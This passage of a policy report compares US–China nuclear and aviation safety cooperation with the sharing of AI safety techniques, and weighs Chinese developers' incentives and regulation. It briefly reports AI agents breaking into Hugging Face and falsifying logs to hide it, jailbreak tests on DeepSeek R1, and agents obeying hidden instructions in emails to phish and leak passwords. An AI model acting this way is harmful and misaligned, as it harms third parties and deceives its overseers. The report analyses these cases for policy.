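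Some practical work continued after the summits ended. In late 2018 international experts removed highly enriched uranium from a research reactor in Nigeria that China had helped to build. The United States had wanted this for years, partly because of fears about the terrorist group Boko Haram, and China played a key role in transporting and storing the uranium, according to CISSM's *Chinese Leadership in Nuclear Security* (2019). But by July 2026 Hecker was describing nuclear technical cooperation between the United States and China as "essentially nonexistent". He saw little support for it in American politics, and likened a recent congressional report on Chinese access to Department of Energy research to the Cox Report.

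This makes the withdrawal test harder to apply than after a sudden break. If cooperation faded over several years, there is no clear before and after to compare. The pandemic also kept foreigners away for reasons unrelated to security.

### The July 2026 dialogue

The center still hosts some Americans. On 28 and 29 July 2026 it held the latest meeting of a Track II dialogue that has met several times since 2018. The organisers were NTI, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, whose deputy director gave one of the opening speeches. CAEA set up the technology center, so the Chinese government was evidently willing to allow the meeting.

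The experts thought AI could help test realistic attack scenarios and track material during transport, but they worried about AI-driven cyberattacks and about staff relying on AI too much. They agreed that humans should remain involved in every decision about AI inside nuclear facilities. Manufacturers hope to make small modular reactors cheaper by building them from standard modules, but the experts thought these reactors would need extra protection that could cancel much of the saving. Both delegations said that no country should attack nuclear facilities in wartime.

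According to these accounts, the agenda was mostly future technology and rules for all countries. Nobody reports that the Chinese experts explained how often their sites fail inspections or that the Americans asked. Such meetings may still be useful in other ways. Hecker cites a review by Brad Roberts, of Lawrence Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, which found that similar semi-official talks on nuclear weapons helped each country understand the other but led to no lasting policy changes.

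### What has lasted?

The center's survival counts against the idea that China kept it going only to please Washington. But the United States had supplied equipment and advice, and China was already paying the running costs when the United States withdrew. China also still has a reason to keep the center open, because teaching foreigners at what it calls the largest and most advanced center of its kind in the Asia-Pacific supports its claim to leadership. So the incentive to run a training center has probably lasted, but it is different from the incentive a reprocessing plant would need to buy better sensors.

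Some skill has probably lasted too. American and Chinese specialists developed the first courses together, aiming to create a Chinese curriculum, and Chinese instructors are still teaching ten years later. Thorpe's list of subjects does not show whether they still teach the methods of 2016 or have improved on them without foreign help.

Results from mock attacks on working sites would be the most informative evidence. If guards performed well at the center but mock thieves regularly got past them at their own plants, the guards would have kept their skills but lacked the incentive to use them. If sites were spending heavily and mock thieves still got in, a lack of know-how would be the more likely problem. It would also help to know whether security spending kept up after the last summit, whether the detectors at enrichment plants now stay on, and how much material is unaccounted for at the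 reprocessing plants.

China has good reason to keep the details secret, since a list of weak sites would help a thief. But without naming any site, CAEA could publish how many surprise inspections it made each year, how many sites failed and how many had fixed the problem by the next visit.

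## Which AI safety techniques could be shared, and at what risk

American laboratories taught Chinese scientists how to measure and guard plutonium, but the United States refused to help them put better locks on their weapons. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Ding tries to explain why a government shares some nuclear safety technologies with a rival and withholds others. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, identifies complexity and trust as the main factors in Ding's account.

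An engineer can explain a simple device with a sketch, but a complex one depends on many choices that its designers never wrote down. Those teaching it therefore have to look at the recipient's equipment, discuss their own and correct mistakes. Each side may learn the other's secrets in these conversations, so governments need a good deal of trust before they allow them, and specialists who have never met have had no chance to build that trust.

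Secrets can leak in either direction. Hecker says that Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, was the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, where China tested its nuclear weapons. With his hosts' permission, he took rocks home for Los Alamos scientists, who wanted to know how strongly the ground at Lop Nur transmits the shock of an explosion. Knowing this helps them estimate a bomb's power from tremors measured far away.

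### Four nuclear cases

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws on Ding to give two reasons why this was possible. Both governments wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling thought a 12-year-old given the concept could understand the mechanics within minutes.

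Chinese specialists asked the United States for help with nuclear weapon locks in the early 1980s. According to Danny Stillman of Los Alamos, who visited Chinese nuclear sites for decades, they asked again in the early 1990s, this time about an older generation of locks. The United States never helped. American officials were apparently unsure how to describe their current locks without revealing too much about the weapons around them. Ding thinks a lack of earlier contact made the problem worse. Clyde Layne, a scientist at Sandia, recalled that his Chinese counterparts had confused the locks with a different technique.

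Under an agreement signed in December 1994, American scientists helped Russian colleagues build something much more complex, an automated system that tracked the location and condition of nuclear weapons and was connected to the warheads. Participants said it helped that they had known one another for years. An American could tell a Russian that an approach would not work, without revealing what the United States had done instead. Such hints pass on tacit knowledge efficiently, but they are very close to the kind that alarmed the Cox committee.

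The United States also decided against giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, reports that policymakers feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had more control over their launch.

| Recipient | Technology | Had the specialists worked together before? | Outcome |
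|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Basic locks | Yes | Shared |
| China, 1980s and 1990s | Locks, including older types | Very little on weapons | Not shared |
| Russia, 1994–2005 | Warhead monitoring | Yes, for years | Shared |
| Pakistan | Locks | Very little | Not shared |

### Complexity or politics?

Earlier contact between weapons scientists fits all four outcomes, while the complexity of the technology alone does not. The United States shared a simple technology with the Soviet Union and a complex one with Russia, but refused to share even the older locks with China, though they should have been easy to explain. However, governments decide whether their weapons scientists may meet, so contact is partly a result of politics.

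Hostility between governments is not a good predictor of sharing either. The Soviet Union received its designs around the time of the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. China received nothing when it first asked, even though Washington and Beijing were cooperating against Moscow at the time.

The political risk to American officials may explain more. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, anyone who approved even an obsolete lock for China's weapons could expect trouble in Congress. That is a plausible reason for the refusal in the 1990s, but it cannot explain why the earlier request also failed. American officials also had more to gain from safer Soviet weapons than from safer Chinese ones, because the Soviet Union had far more missiles that could reach American cities.

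Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. The most reasonable reading is that complexity determines how much contact a transfer needs, and politics determines whether officials will allow that much contact. But American specialists spent years teaching Chinese officials how to judge a new jet, the ARJ-21. That work was complex and relied heavily on tacit knowledge, yet it caused no comparable alarm because it didn't require discussing warheads. So with any AI technique, it makes sense to ask how closely the two sides would have to work together and what else the recipient would see in the process.

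### Four risks of cooperating on AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues ask similar questions about AI in more detail. They consider four risks:

- The research could make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country that shares it.
- It could expose other national secrets. For example, researchers who estimate what an AI cyberattack could do to a power grid need to know the grid's weaknesses.
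- It could give a rival the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

They apply these tests to four areas of work and conclude that verification and shared protocols carry less risk than infrastructure and evaluation.

Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system is true, such as a developer's claim that it trained a model on a certain set of data or used no more than a certain amount of computing power. The checker needs to learn only whether the claim is true. American and Russian scientists worked on the same problem with plutonium. A full measurement of a warhead's radiation would have revealed the mass, age and composition of its material, so they built a device that showed only a yes or no result for questions agreed in advance, such as whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium. They demonstrated it at Los Alamos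 in 2000, but the two governments never used it to verify an agreement.

Verification has its own risks. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips will also see how the owner guards it. A country that helps to design a verification tool could hide a flaw that lets it cheat, though Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws. Some methods also don't work yet. For example, mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification are still inadequate for language models.

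Shared protocols are written procedures, such as rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They carry little risk because they mostly contain what both sides already know, but this also means a recipient may learn very little from them. Bucknall and colleagues chose not to examine the benefits of cooperation in each area, so a government can use their conclusion to identify the least risky areas but not the most beneficial ones.

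Agreeing on a protocol still has some value, because the two sides have to find out whether they mean the same things by the same words. The nuclear laboratory exchange produced a US–China glossary of terms for protecting and accounting for nuclear material. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) does some of this work for AI. It compares 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and finds at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. Agreement was strong, for example, on the need to tell users how a system works. The documents were collected in April 2024 and include an American executive order that has since been rescinded. They also show only what officials and companies say worries them, which may differ from what they spend money on.

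### How different techniques travel

The table sorts AI safety techniques by how a recipient would get them.

| Technique | What the recipient must already have | What capability it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | A model, computing power and engineers who can reproduce a paper | A more useful product, and occasionally a more efficient design |
| Evaluation procedures | A model to test and, for dangerous subjects, experts to judge the answers | Ways to get better performance from the model, and a score to train towards |
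| Incident reports | Similar systems, and staff willing to report | Very little, unless a report explains how to repeat an attack |
| Security practice | Control of its own computers, and trained security staff | No direct gain, but rivals would find its models harder to steal |
| Training methods taught through access to models or staff | An advanced model and the computing power to retrain it | Working knowledge of how a leading developer builds its models |

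Published methods need the least contact. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and the developer trains a second model to give each answer a score that predicts their choices:

chance that people prefer answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 73%. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers with high scores. Anyone can read how to do this, but a developer cannot learn from the formula how to choose the people who compare answers, what to tell them, or how to notice that the model has merely learned to flatter them.

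The method also makes a model more useful, so a developer has commercial reasons to adopt it. It works for whatever values the developer prefers. RAND points out that it can train a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology or to respect freedom and equality.

Research into what happens inside a model can have less predictable side effects. According to RAND, in a few cases it has inspired new designs that are more efficient but no safer. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

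Evaluation procedures are harder to share safely, because the most informative part of a test can also be the most useful for building a better model. For example, testers checking whether a model could help someone attack a computer network need to know how to get its best performance, because a poorly prompted model may fail and look harmless. One such technique was to tell a model to "think step by step". This improved results on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues report that some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A good test of hacking ability also gives a developer a score to improve if it wants a model that hacks well.

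Other evaluation work is less sensitive. Two countries could jointly test whether models produce false or biased answers, or study how to tell whether a model saw the test questions during training. They could also share the software that runs tests while keeping the dangerous questions private. The UK's AI Safety Institute and a Singaporean foundation have each built such software, and an international network of safety institutes used both in a trial. Bucknall and colleagues also see less risk in jointly testing the systems that monitor a model for misuse or sabotage than in testing the model itself.

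Incident reports are easy to share because a reader can learn from a failure without seeing the model. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss whatever developers keep private. If countries agreed on what counts as an incident, they could compare their records. RAND thinks the United States could learn from China here, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. However, a common reporting form does not ensure that people will use it. Chinese airlines had flight recorders for years before Shanghai Airlines changed its penalties and its pilots started reporting their mistakes.

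Security practice mostly concerns protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Developers will not tell rivals exactly how they guard their own weights, but Bucknall and colleagues think they could agree on technical standards, as countries have done for encryption equipment. The recipient would still need people who can apply the standard and managers willing to accept the inconvenience. Better security would make the recipient's models harder for criminals and terrorists to steal, which is good for everyone, without making the models more capable. It would also make them harder for American spies to examine, which some in Washington would see as a drawback.

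Some training methods are hard to learn without access to a developer's models or staff. An experienced engineer can look at a training run that is going wrong and suggest what to change, much as the FAA's test pilot could improve a test plan for the ARJ-21. But the same skill would probably also help her make a model more capable. It is also hard to limit what people learn from working together. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company, and in 2015 a team there published a design that greatly advanced AI worldwide.

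Ding's theory suggests that this last kind of sharing would need the most trust. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety. But most of this contact is academic, and academics usually cannot show one another how a company trains its best model. Relationships between specialists also don't guarantee that governments will keep cooperating. The two countries had decades of contact on nuclear security, yet NTI now calls its unofficial dialogue "a rare opportunity" for American and Chinese experts to exchange views.

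### Better brakes and faster cars

RAND warns that safety techniques could increase the total danger even if they work. If Chinese AI became more reliable, the Chinese government might trust it enough to use it in weapons or essential services. That could make China a stronger military rival, or cause a crisis if the AI was still not reliable enough.

A safety technique can lead to more accidents if it encourages people to use AI more. Suppose an organisation uses an AI system for 1,000 risky tasks a year, each with a 1% chance of causing an accident. It should expect ten accidents a year. If a new technique halves the risk and nothing else changes, it should expect five. If it also triples the number of tasks, it should expect 15. With the risk halved, the total falls only if the number of tasks less than doubles. The accidents could also become more serious as people trust the system with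 more important tasks.

Hatz describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which developers who invest in safety feel able to release less mature systems sooner. The danger is particularly great when competitors are closely matched. A model can show that this is possible but not how often it happens.

Chinese aviation shows that growth doesn't always cancel out safety gains. After the Baotou crash, Chinese airlines flew more than three times as many hours a year as they had in the 1990s. Yet deadly crashes fell from about one a year to none for more than five years, until the Yichun crash of August 2010. Yang Yuanyuan's limits on growth probably helped. An AI developer that received safety techniques without similar limits might behave differently.

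How far the warning applies depends on what is holding a developer back. If it will release a model whether or not the model is safe, better safety techniques will mostly prevent accidents. The danger is greater with an army that has not yet adopted a system because its officers don't trust it. This supports giving priority to sharing techniques that detect problems over ones that make a system more dependable, since a good test can give an organisation a reason to wait. But if the system passes, the test may also persuade the officers to adopt it.

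RAND recommends focusing on less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, though it accepts that even these could encourage faster deployment. It also favours talking to Chinese experts now, because a government that waits for an emergency may find that its specialists have no Chinese contacts.

### If the methods are public, what is left to teach?

One reply to these worries is that the United States can't withhold what researchers have already published. Researchers in both countries also publish safety work. In 2023, for example, Chinese researchers published Safe RLHF, a variant of learning from human feedback that treats an answer's helpfulness and harmfulness separately.

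RAND considers a stronger version of this argument, that China's skilled researchers will sooner or later discover most of what American researchers keep secret. It accepts that this is partly true but replies that even a few months' lead could be an important advantage, especially if progress speeds up. Nuclear history gives the argument some support. The Soviet Union stopped helping China's weapons programme in the late 1950s, yet China exploded a fission bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb 32 months later. Hecker thinks the programme would have been less likely to succeed if it had continued to rely on Soviet help.

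Even when anyone can read a method, the know-how to use it may be scarce. This seems less likely for techniques that also improve a product. A Chinese company that wants customers has to learn how to make a model follow instructions, and it can hire people, read papers and practise until it succeeds. American help would add little, and what it added could also make the company's models more capable.

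Developers are more likely to lack know-how in work that customers never see, such as testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon, monitoring it for sabotage or protecting its weights, because a company can sell a product for years without becoming good at any of these. American teaching could therefore make more difference here, and apart from the most sensitive tests, it would add less to the recipient's capabilities. RAND judged in January 2025 that the United States clearly led China in technical safety work, which suggests that it had something to teach. But Chinese developers may have the skill to do the same work and simply have had less reason to do it. By 2014, Brandt and Hecker thought China could build any nuclear security technology it found essential.

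### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Many of the works that Hatz reviews list differences between AI and nuclear technology, several of which matter for sharing safety techniques. AI is software, it changes fast, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree about its dangers the way they agreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

Safety techniques are much harder to separate from capabilities in AI than in nuclear weapons. Learning from human feedback makes an AI model more useful, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the explosion any bigger. The fear about Pakistan's readiness shows that nuclear safety technology could also have side effects, but those depended on how Pakistan's generals would react.

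Unlike plutonium, software is also easy to copy. When plutonium goes missing from a site, an inventory check can reveal the loss. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so nothing is missing. Safety techniques are easy to copy too. A company that receives a useful testing program can pass it to every other developer in its country within a day, without a training centre. But once the United States has shared the program, it can't take it back if relations worsen or control who receives it next.

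The nuclear and aviation programmes also moved slowly by the standards of AI. The Center of Excellence opened five years after the two governments agreed to build it, and aviation officials took twelve years to finish their procedures for recognising each other's work on airworthiness. A method for testing today's AI models could become obsolete in far less time. Teaching people how to design a test, or when to stop a project, would probably stay useful for longer than teaching them a particular test.

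Hatz argues that history is useful even where it does not match the present, because failed policies can serve as warnings. One such failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a United States proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chinese officials could see an offer of safety techniques the same way if it gave Americans access to Chinese models or made China depend on American tools.

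The most important difference may be that much of the know-how about training advanced AI models belongs to the private companies that build them, whereas the US government controlled the designs of its nuclear locks and could decide to give them away. Aviation is a closer comparison in that respect, since Boeing did a lot of the teaching. But Boeing was selling aircraft to the airlines it taught and each crash threatened its sales, while an American AI company would be teaching its competitors.

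## Whether Chinese AI developers would have reason to use shared techniques

If an American laboratory gave a Chinese developer a good method for testing whether a model can break into computer networks, the developer would have to pay engineers to run the test, and a bad result might delay the model's release. Most customers would never know whether the company had run it. Chinese airlines and nuclear plants also had to pay for safety work that their customers couldn't see, but several outside pressures gave them a reason to do it. The table compares those pressures with their nearest equivalents for Chinese AI developers at the end of 2026.

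| Pressure | Aviation | Nuclear | Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign regulator that can close a market | The FAA could restrict flights to the United States | Washington wanted stronger export controls before it allowed nuclear sales | The European Union can restrict risky models; American restrictions mostly have other purposes |
| A domestic regulator that can halt growth | The CAAC limited new airlines and flights | The government stopped approving reactors for 19 months | Regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, mainly over its content |
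| A supplier that profits from the buyer's safety | Boeing | Westinghouse, to some extent | None with a comparable interest |
| Peers who share a reputation | IATA members | Reactor operators worldwide | Companies that signed voluntary commitments |
| Accidents nobody can deny | Crashes | Fukushima | Break-ins by American AI agents |

### Foreign regulators

A Chinese developer could lose foreign business for many reasons, and few of them have to do with the risks that shared techniques would reduce. The reason matters. A company that cares only about profit will pay for a safety test if

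cost of the test < (chance of losing the market without it − chance with it) × value of the market

Suppose a safety test costs a Chinese AI developer 20 million yuan a year, and the developer sells to a foreign market worth 500 million. If testing cuts the chance of losing that market from 10% to 2%, it is worth 40 million yuan and the developer will pay for it. If the 10% risk is instead that a foreign government will close the market for reasons unrelated to safety, testing doesn't reduce the risk and is worth nothing to the developer.

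Most American restrictions on Chinese AI resemble the second case. On 1 December China's commerce ministry complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, and that new American rules would limit access to computing power abroad, according to World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政*. Testing its models for dangerous behaviour would not clear a start-up of stealing secrets. Safer Chinese models would not obviously change President Trump's position on chips either. He said in November that he wanted China to get only older American chips and would accept selling it none, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

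The FAA's threat was different because China could remove it by improving its oversight. The United States could in principle attach safety conditions to chips in the same way. It already sets conditions on export licences, and it approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). But Chinese developers can use Chinese chips, whereas Chinese airlines had no substitute for American airports. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that Chinese companies have ordered few of the best Nvidia chips they can get under licence because China is building its own industry. He also thinks that industry is probably many years behind, so the United States would still have some leverage.

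The European Union's position is closer to the FAA's. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. An accompanying code of practice covers the risks that a model will help with weapons or cyberattacks, as well as loss of control, meaning an AI system acting in ways that people can't stop or correct. The European Commission can fine a company or make it withdraw a model, but it has had these powers only since August 2026.

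European rules also matter only to companies that want European customers. China Northwest had no American flights for the FAA to restrict, and a developer that earns its money in China similarly has little European business to restrict. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models for anyone to download, and a ban cannot recall those models. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 over privacy, but Italians could still run the model on their own computers.

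### What Chinese regulators check

China's own regulators have more immediate power. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and register the service, before offering it to the Chinese public. Companies are still registering services. Headlines on Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) mention three newly registered services in Shanghai in June 2026, two in Beijing in July and two more in Shanghai in September.

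Regulators judge applications largely by the model's outputs. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published requirements for the assessment. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of harm, such as undermining socialist values, discrimination and invasion of privacy. Its model must give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions that the developer has marked for refusal, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer. This last limit prevents a model that refuses everything from passing.

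Providers still have duties after they release a service. If it produces illegal content, the provider has to stop generating it, remove it, adjust the model and report the matter to the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service, which is a serious penalty for a business with mostly Chinese customers.

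Dangerous capabilities get much less attention. The 2024 document tells developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help users write malware or make biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. A developer could meet every numerical requirement without finding out whether its model can attack a power grid.

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers these dangers more fully. Chinese authorities published the first version in September 2024. The second, published a year later, gave more attention to loss of control. Both recommend measures to developers and carry no penalties. Version 3.0 has the same limit, because such guidance binds a company only if a law, regulation or mandatory standard adopts it. The guidance can still influence a company that expects the recommendations to become rules, and regulators can use it to decide what to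 look for.

The registration rules also start at public release, and the 2023 measures don't cover research or internal use as long as the company doesn't offer the service to the Chinese public. This makes sense for political content, because a chatbot can't mislead the public before its release. It makes less sense for AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves and can do damage while their developers are still testing them.

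### Warnings from the top

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping telling a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are weak evidence of how widely Chinese officials share Xi's concern.

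Aviation gives a reason for caution, because Chinese airliners were still crashing in 2002 even though Jiang Zemin had demanded better airline management in late 1991. Yang Yuanyuan improved safety because he could refuse airlines permission to grow and the Party leadership wanted him to. AI regulators could also refuse to register a model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities. They would need a new requirement and people who could judge the results, but not a new agency. But Beijing also wants Chinese AI to catch up with American AI, so a regulator who delayed a leading model would need support against officials with that goal.

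The China AI Safety and Development Association, which serves as China's AI safety institute, could supply some of the expertise. Formed in 2025, it brings together existing Chinese research institutions and represents China in talks with safety institutes abroad. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, who warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. The association could help write a test or explain one that American specialists had shared. But it isn't a regulator and can't stop a model's release, so another body would have to require developers to use the test.

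### Suppliers and peers

No company in AI is in the position of Boeing, whose future sales depended on its customers' safety. If a Chinese model helps someone attack a hospital, few people will blame the chipmaker. Nvidia's main interest is being allowed to sell. The Khaleej Times reports that, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer, the company asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on proposed American licence conditions and passed their position on to officials.

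Chinese developers are themselves suppliers, which may eventually give them a better incentive to use shared techniques. A foreign bank that builds its customer service on a Chinese model would suffer if a stranger could trick the model into revealing account details, so it could demand test results before signing a contract. Banks have less reason to ask whether the model could help design a pathogen, since that would harm the public far more than the bank.

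AI developers are influenced somewhat by what their peers do. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance, including promises to set up safety teams and test their models. American companies, but no Chinese ones, have now signed a similar accord with the White House. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to adopt minimum internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

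Two national groups are a poor substitute for the nuclear operators' worldwide association. Reactor operators help one another partly because they rarely compete for customers, and confidential reviews let them admit problems. AI companies, however, compete everywhere. If a Chinese model caused a disaster, foreign governments might well become suspicious of all Chinese models, so Chinese developers share a reputation to some extent, but an American rival might gain from the disaster. Chinese companies therefore probably have a stronger incentive to help one another than Chinese and American companies do.

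### Accidents

The most visible AI accidents of 2026 involved American companies. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Within a week of the Fukushima accident in Japan, Beijing had ordered inspections at every Chinese nuclear plant and stopped approving new ones. The AI break-ins could have prompted a similar reaction, but the most visible Chinese response has been an agreement to set up a hotline. One reason for the difference may be that the break-ins didn't force a city to evacuate. Chinese officials can also tell themselves that the failures were OpenAI's, much as Chinese weapons scientists first told Hecker that nuclear terrorism was a foreign problem.

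AI accidents are also easier to deny than plane crashes. The agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and outsiders learned of the break-in because a victim noticed it. An attacker who uses a downloaded Chinese model may leave no sign of which model it was. The developer can also say, sometimes truthfully, that the attacker had removed the model's safeguards.

Even an honest government could have trouble proving that an incident was an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that agents inside its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. This difficulty gives governments a strong reason to want warnings from each other, but it gives an individual company much less reason to want them unless its government puts pressure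 on it.

### How Chinese models have done in tests

Two 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models suggest where the company had put its effort. In January, Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested DeepSeek's R1 with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. They randomly chose 50 requests from a public collection of harmful ones, on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. An automated program reworded the requests to get past the model's safeguards, a technique known as jailbreaking.

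R1 complied with all 50 requests. With so few requests, its true compliance rate could be somewhat lower, but not by much, because a model that complied 94% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of complying with all 50. In the same comparison, OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26% of requests and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 96%.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US Commerce Department, reported similar results in September 2025. When the center used a common jailbreaking technique, an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The center also tested whether agents carrying out tasks for a user would follow an attacker's hidden instructions, for instance in an email. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to do so. In simulations, they sent phishing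 emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

Both testers had something to gain from an alarming result, since Cisco sells security products and the Commerce Department was promoting American AI. Some of the American models in the government's comparison were also several months newer than R1. Neither test covers the models Chinese companies release today. Still, the testers' incentives and the age difference don't easily explain a gap as large as 94% to 8%.

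DeepSeek was apparently much more careful about politics. According to the American center, DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. Some of this may come from Chinese training data rather than deliberate training. But one would expect this contrast if companies work on the risks their regulator checks. It resembles the gap Yasuda describes between China's exported food, which foreign buyers inspect, and the food it sells at home.

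The comparison is not entirely fair, because refusing to discuss a banned subject is easier than resisting a clever attacker. A filter can look for a politician's name, but it may miss a request for malware that someone has split into ten innocent-looking parts.

### Missing skill or missing effort?

Llama's score is the best evidence against attributing DeepSeek's score to a simple lack of skill. Meta had plenty of money and experienced researchers, and its model did almost as badly on Cisco's test, so inexperience is not the only thing that can produce such a result. Another possible cause is that both companies publish their models for download. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its refusals, so the developer may see little point in making those refusals hard to defeat.

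DeepSeek also had safety methods it could use when it wanted to. It reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that R1 became considerably safer when it added filters that screen conversations on its service. People who download the model don't get these filters. Other Chinese researchers can test for more exotic dangers. In July 2025 the state-supported Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published tests of whether leading models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, deceive people, or copy themselves.

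Chinese AI companies may have too little reason to spend money on safety techniques that Chinese researchers already know. The companies have fought a price war since 2024, which leaves them little money for work that customers do not notice. Advanced chips are also scarce, so long safety tests use computing power that could otherwise train models or serve paying users.

There is still a serious case that Chinese developers lack the necessary skill. A company can't learn from a published test report how to run the test on its next model every few weeks, or what to do when the result is ambiguous. Testing whether a model would help someone make biological weapons takes biologists who know which answers would really help a terrorist, and there are few of them. RAND's view that the United States leads in technical safety work supports this explanation. A company whose safety staff spend their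 time preparing for registration may also have nobody who knows how to look for sabotage by an AI agent, and it might not realise that it has a problem.

A lack of incentives could have caused that lack of skill. If no regulator asks about sabotage, companies will not hire people who study it, and students will choose other subjects. Companies would then lack the know-how, and American teaching would help for as long as someone kept paying the people who had been taught. Bunn described a similar problem at Russian nuclear sites.

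No one yet knows how to manage some AI risks. Yi Zeng, another leader of the China AI Safety and Development Association, said in April 2026 that there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, safe enough to avoid a catastrophe. The United States can't teach China to solve a problem it hasn't solved itself, but it could share research, or warn China about approaches that have failed.

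A new rule would help to show whether companies lack a reason to do the work or the skill to do it. Suppose regulators required a test for cyberattack skills. If most companies passed an honest version within a few months, they had mainly lacked a reason, but if they hired people, spent money and kept failing, they had lacked skill. The content rules are a partial precedent. Once companies had to register to reach the Chinese public, they learned to build filters and question banks that few had needed before.

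### The 2026 dialogue

The US and Chinese governments spent much of 2026 arranging to talk about these problems. They had held one round of talks on AI in May 2024, and their presidents agreed that November that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped until Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when both sides agreed to start a regular dialogue. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. The talks began after about four months.

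China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session of the AI dialogue took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Their seniority gives the dialogue weight, but holding it within trade negotiations ties AI safety to tariffs, and a trade dispute could end both sets of talks. Aviation cooperation relied much more on specialists who met regularly and knew the work.

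Later that month, the two presidents agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they did not settle on a name for the subject. The White House text uses "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text uses "AI." *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respects the American wording, without adopting it.

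Governments could use a hotline only if they learned of incidents to report. Chinese technology policy specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home and then agree on when to notify each other. Chinese rules already require some reporting, as RAND noted, but a duty to report illegal content would not necessarily make a company disclose that one of its agents had broken into a foreign server. Reporting would also depend on what happens to the people who report. Chinese pilots had good reasons to stay silent until Shanghai Airlines changed its penalties.

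On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say which tests, or whether companies would take part.

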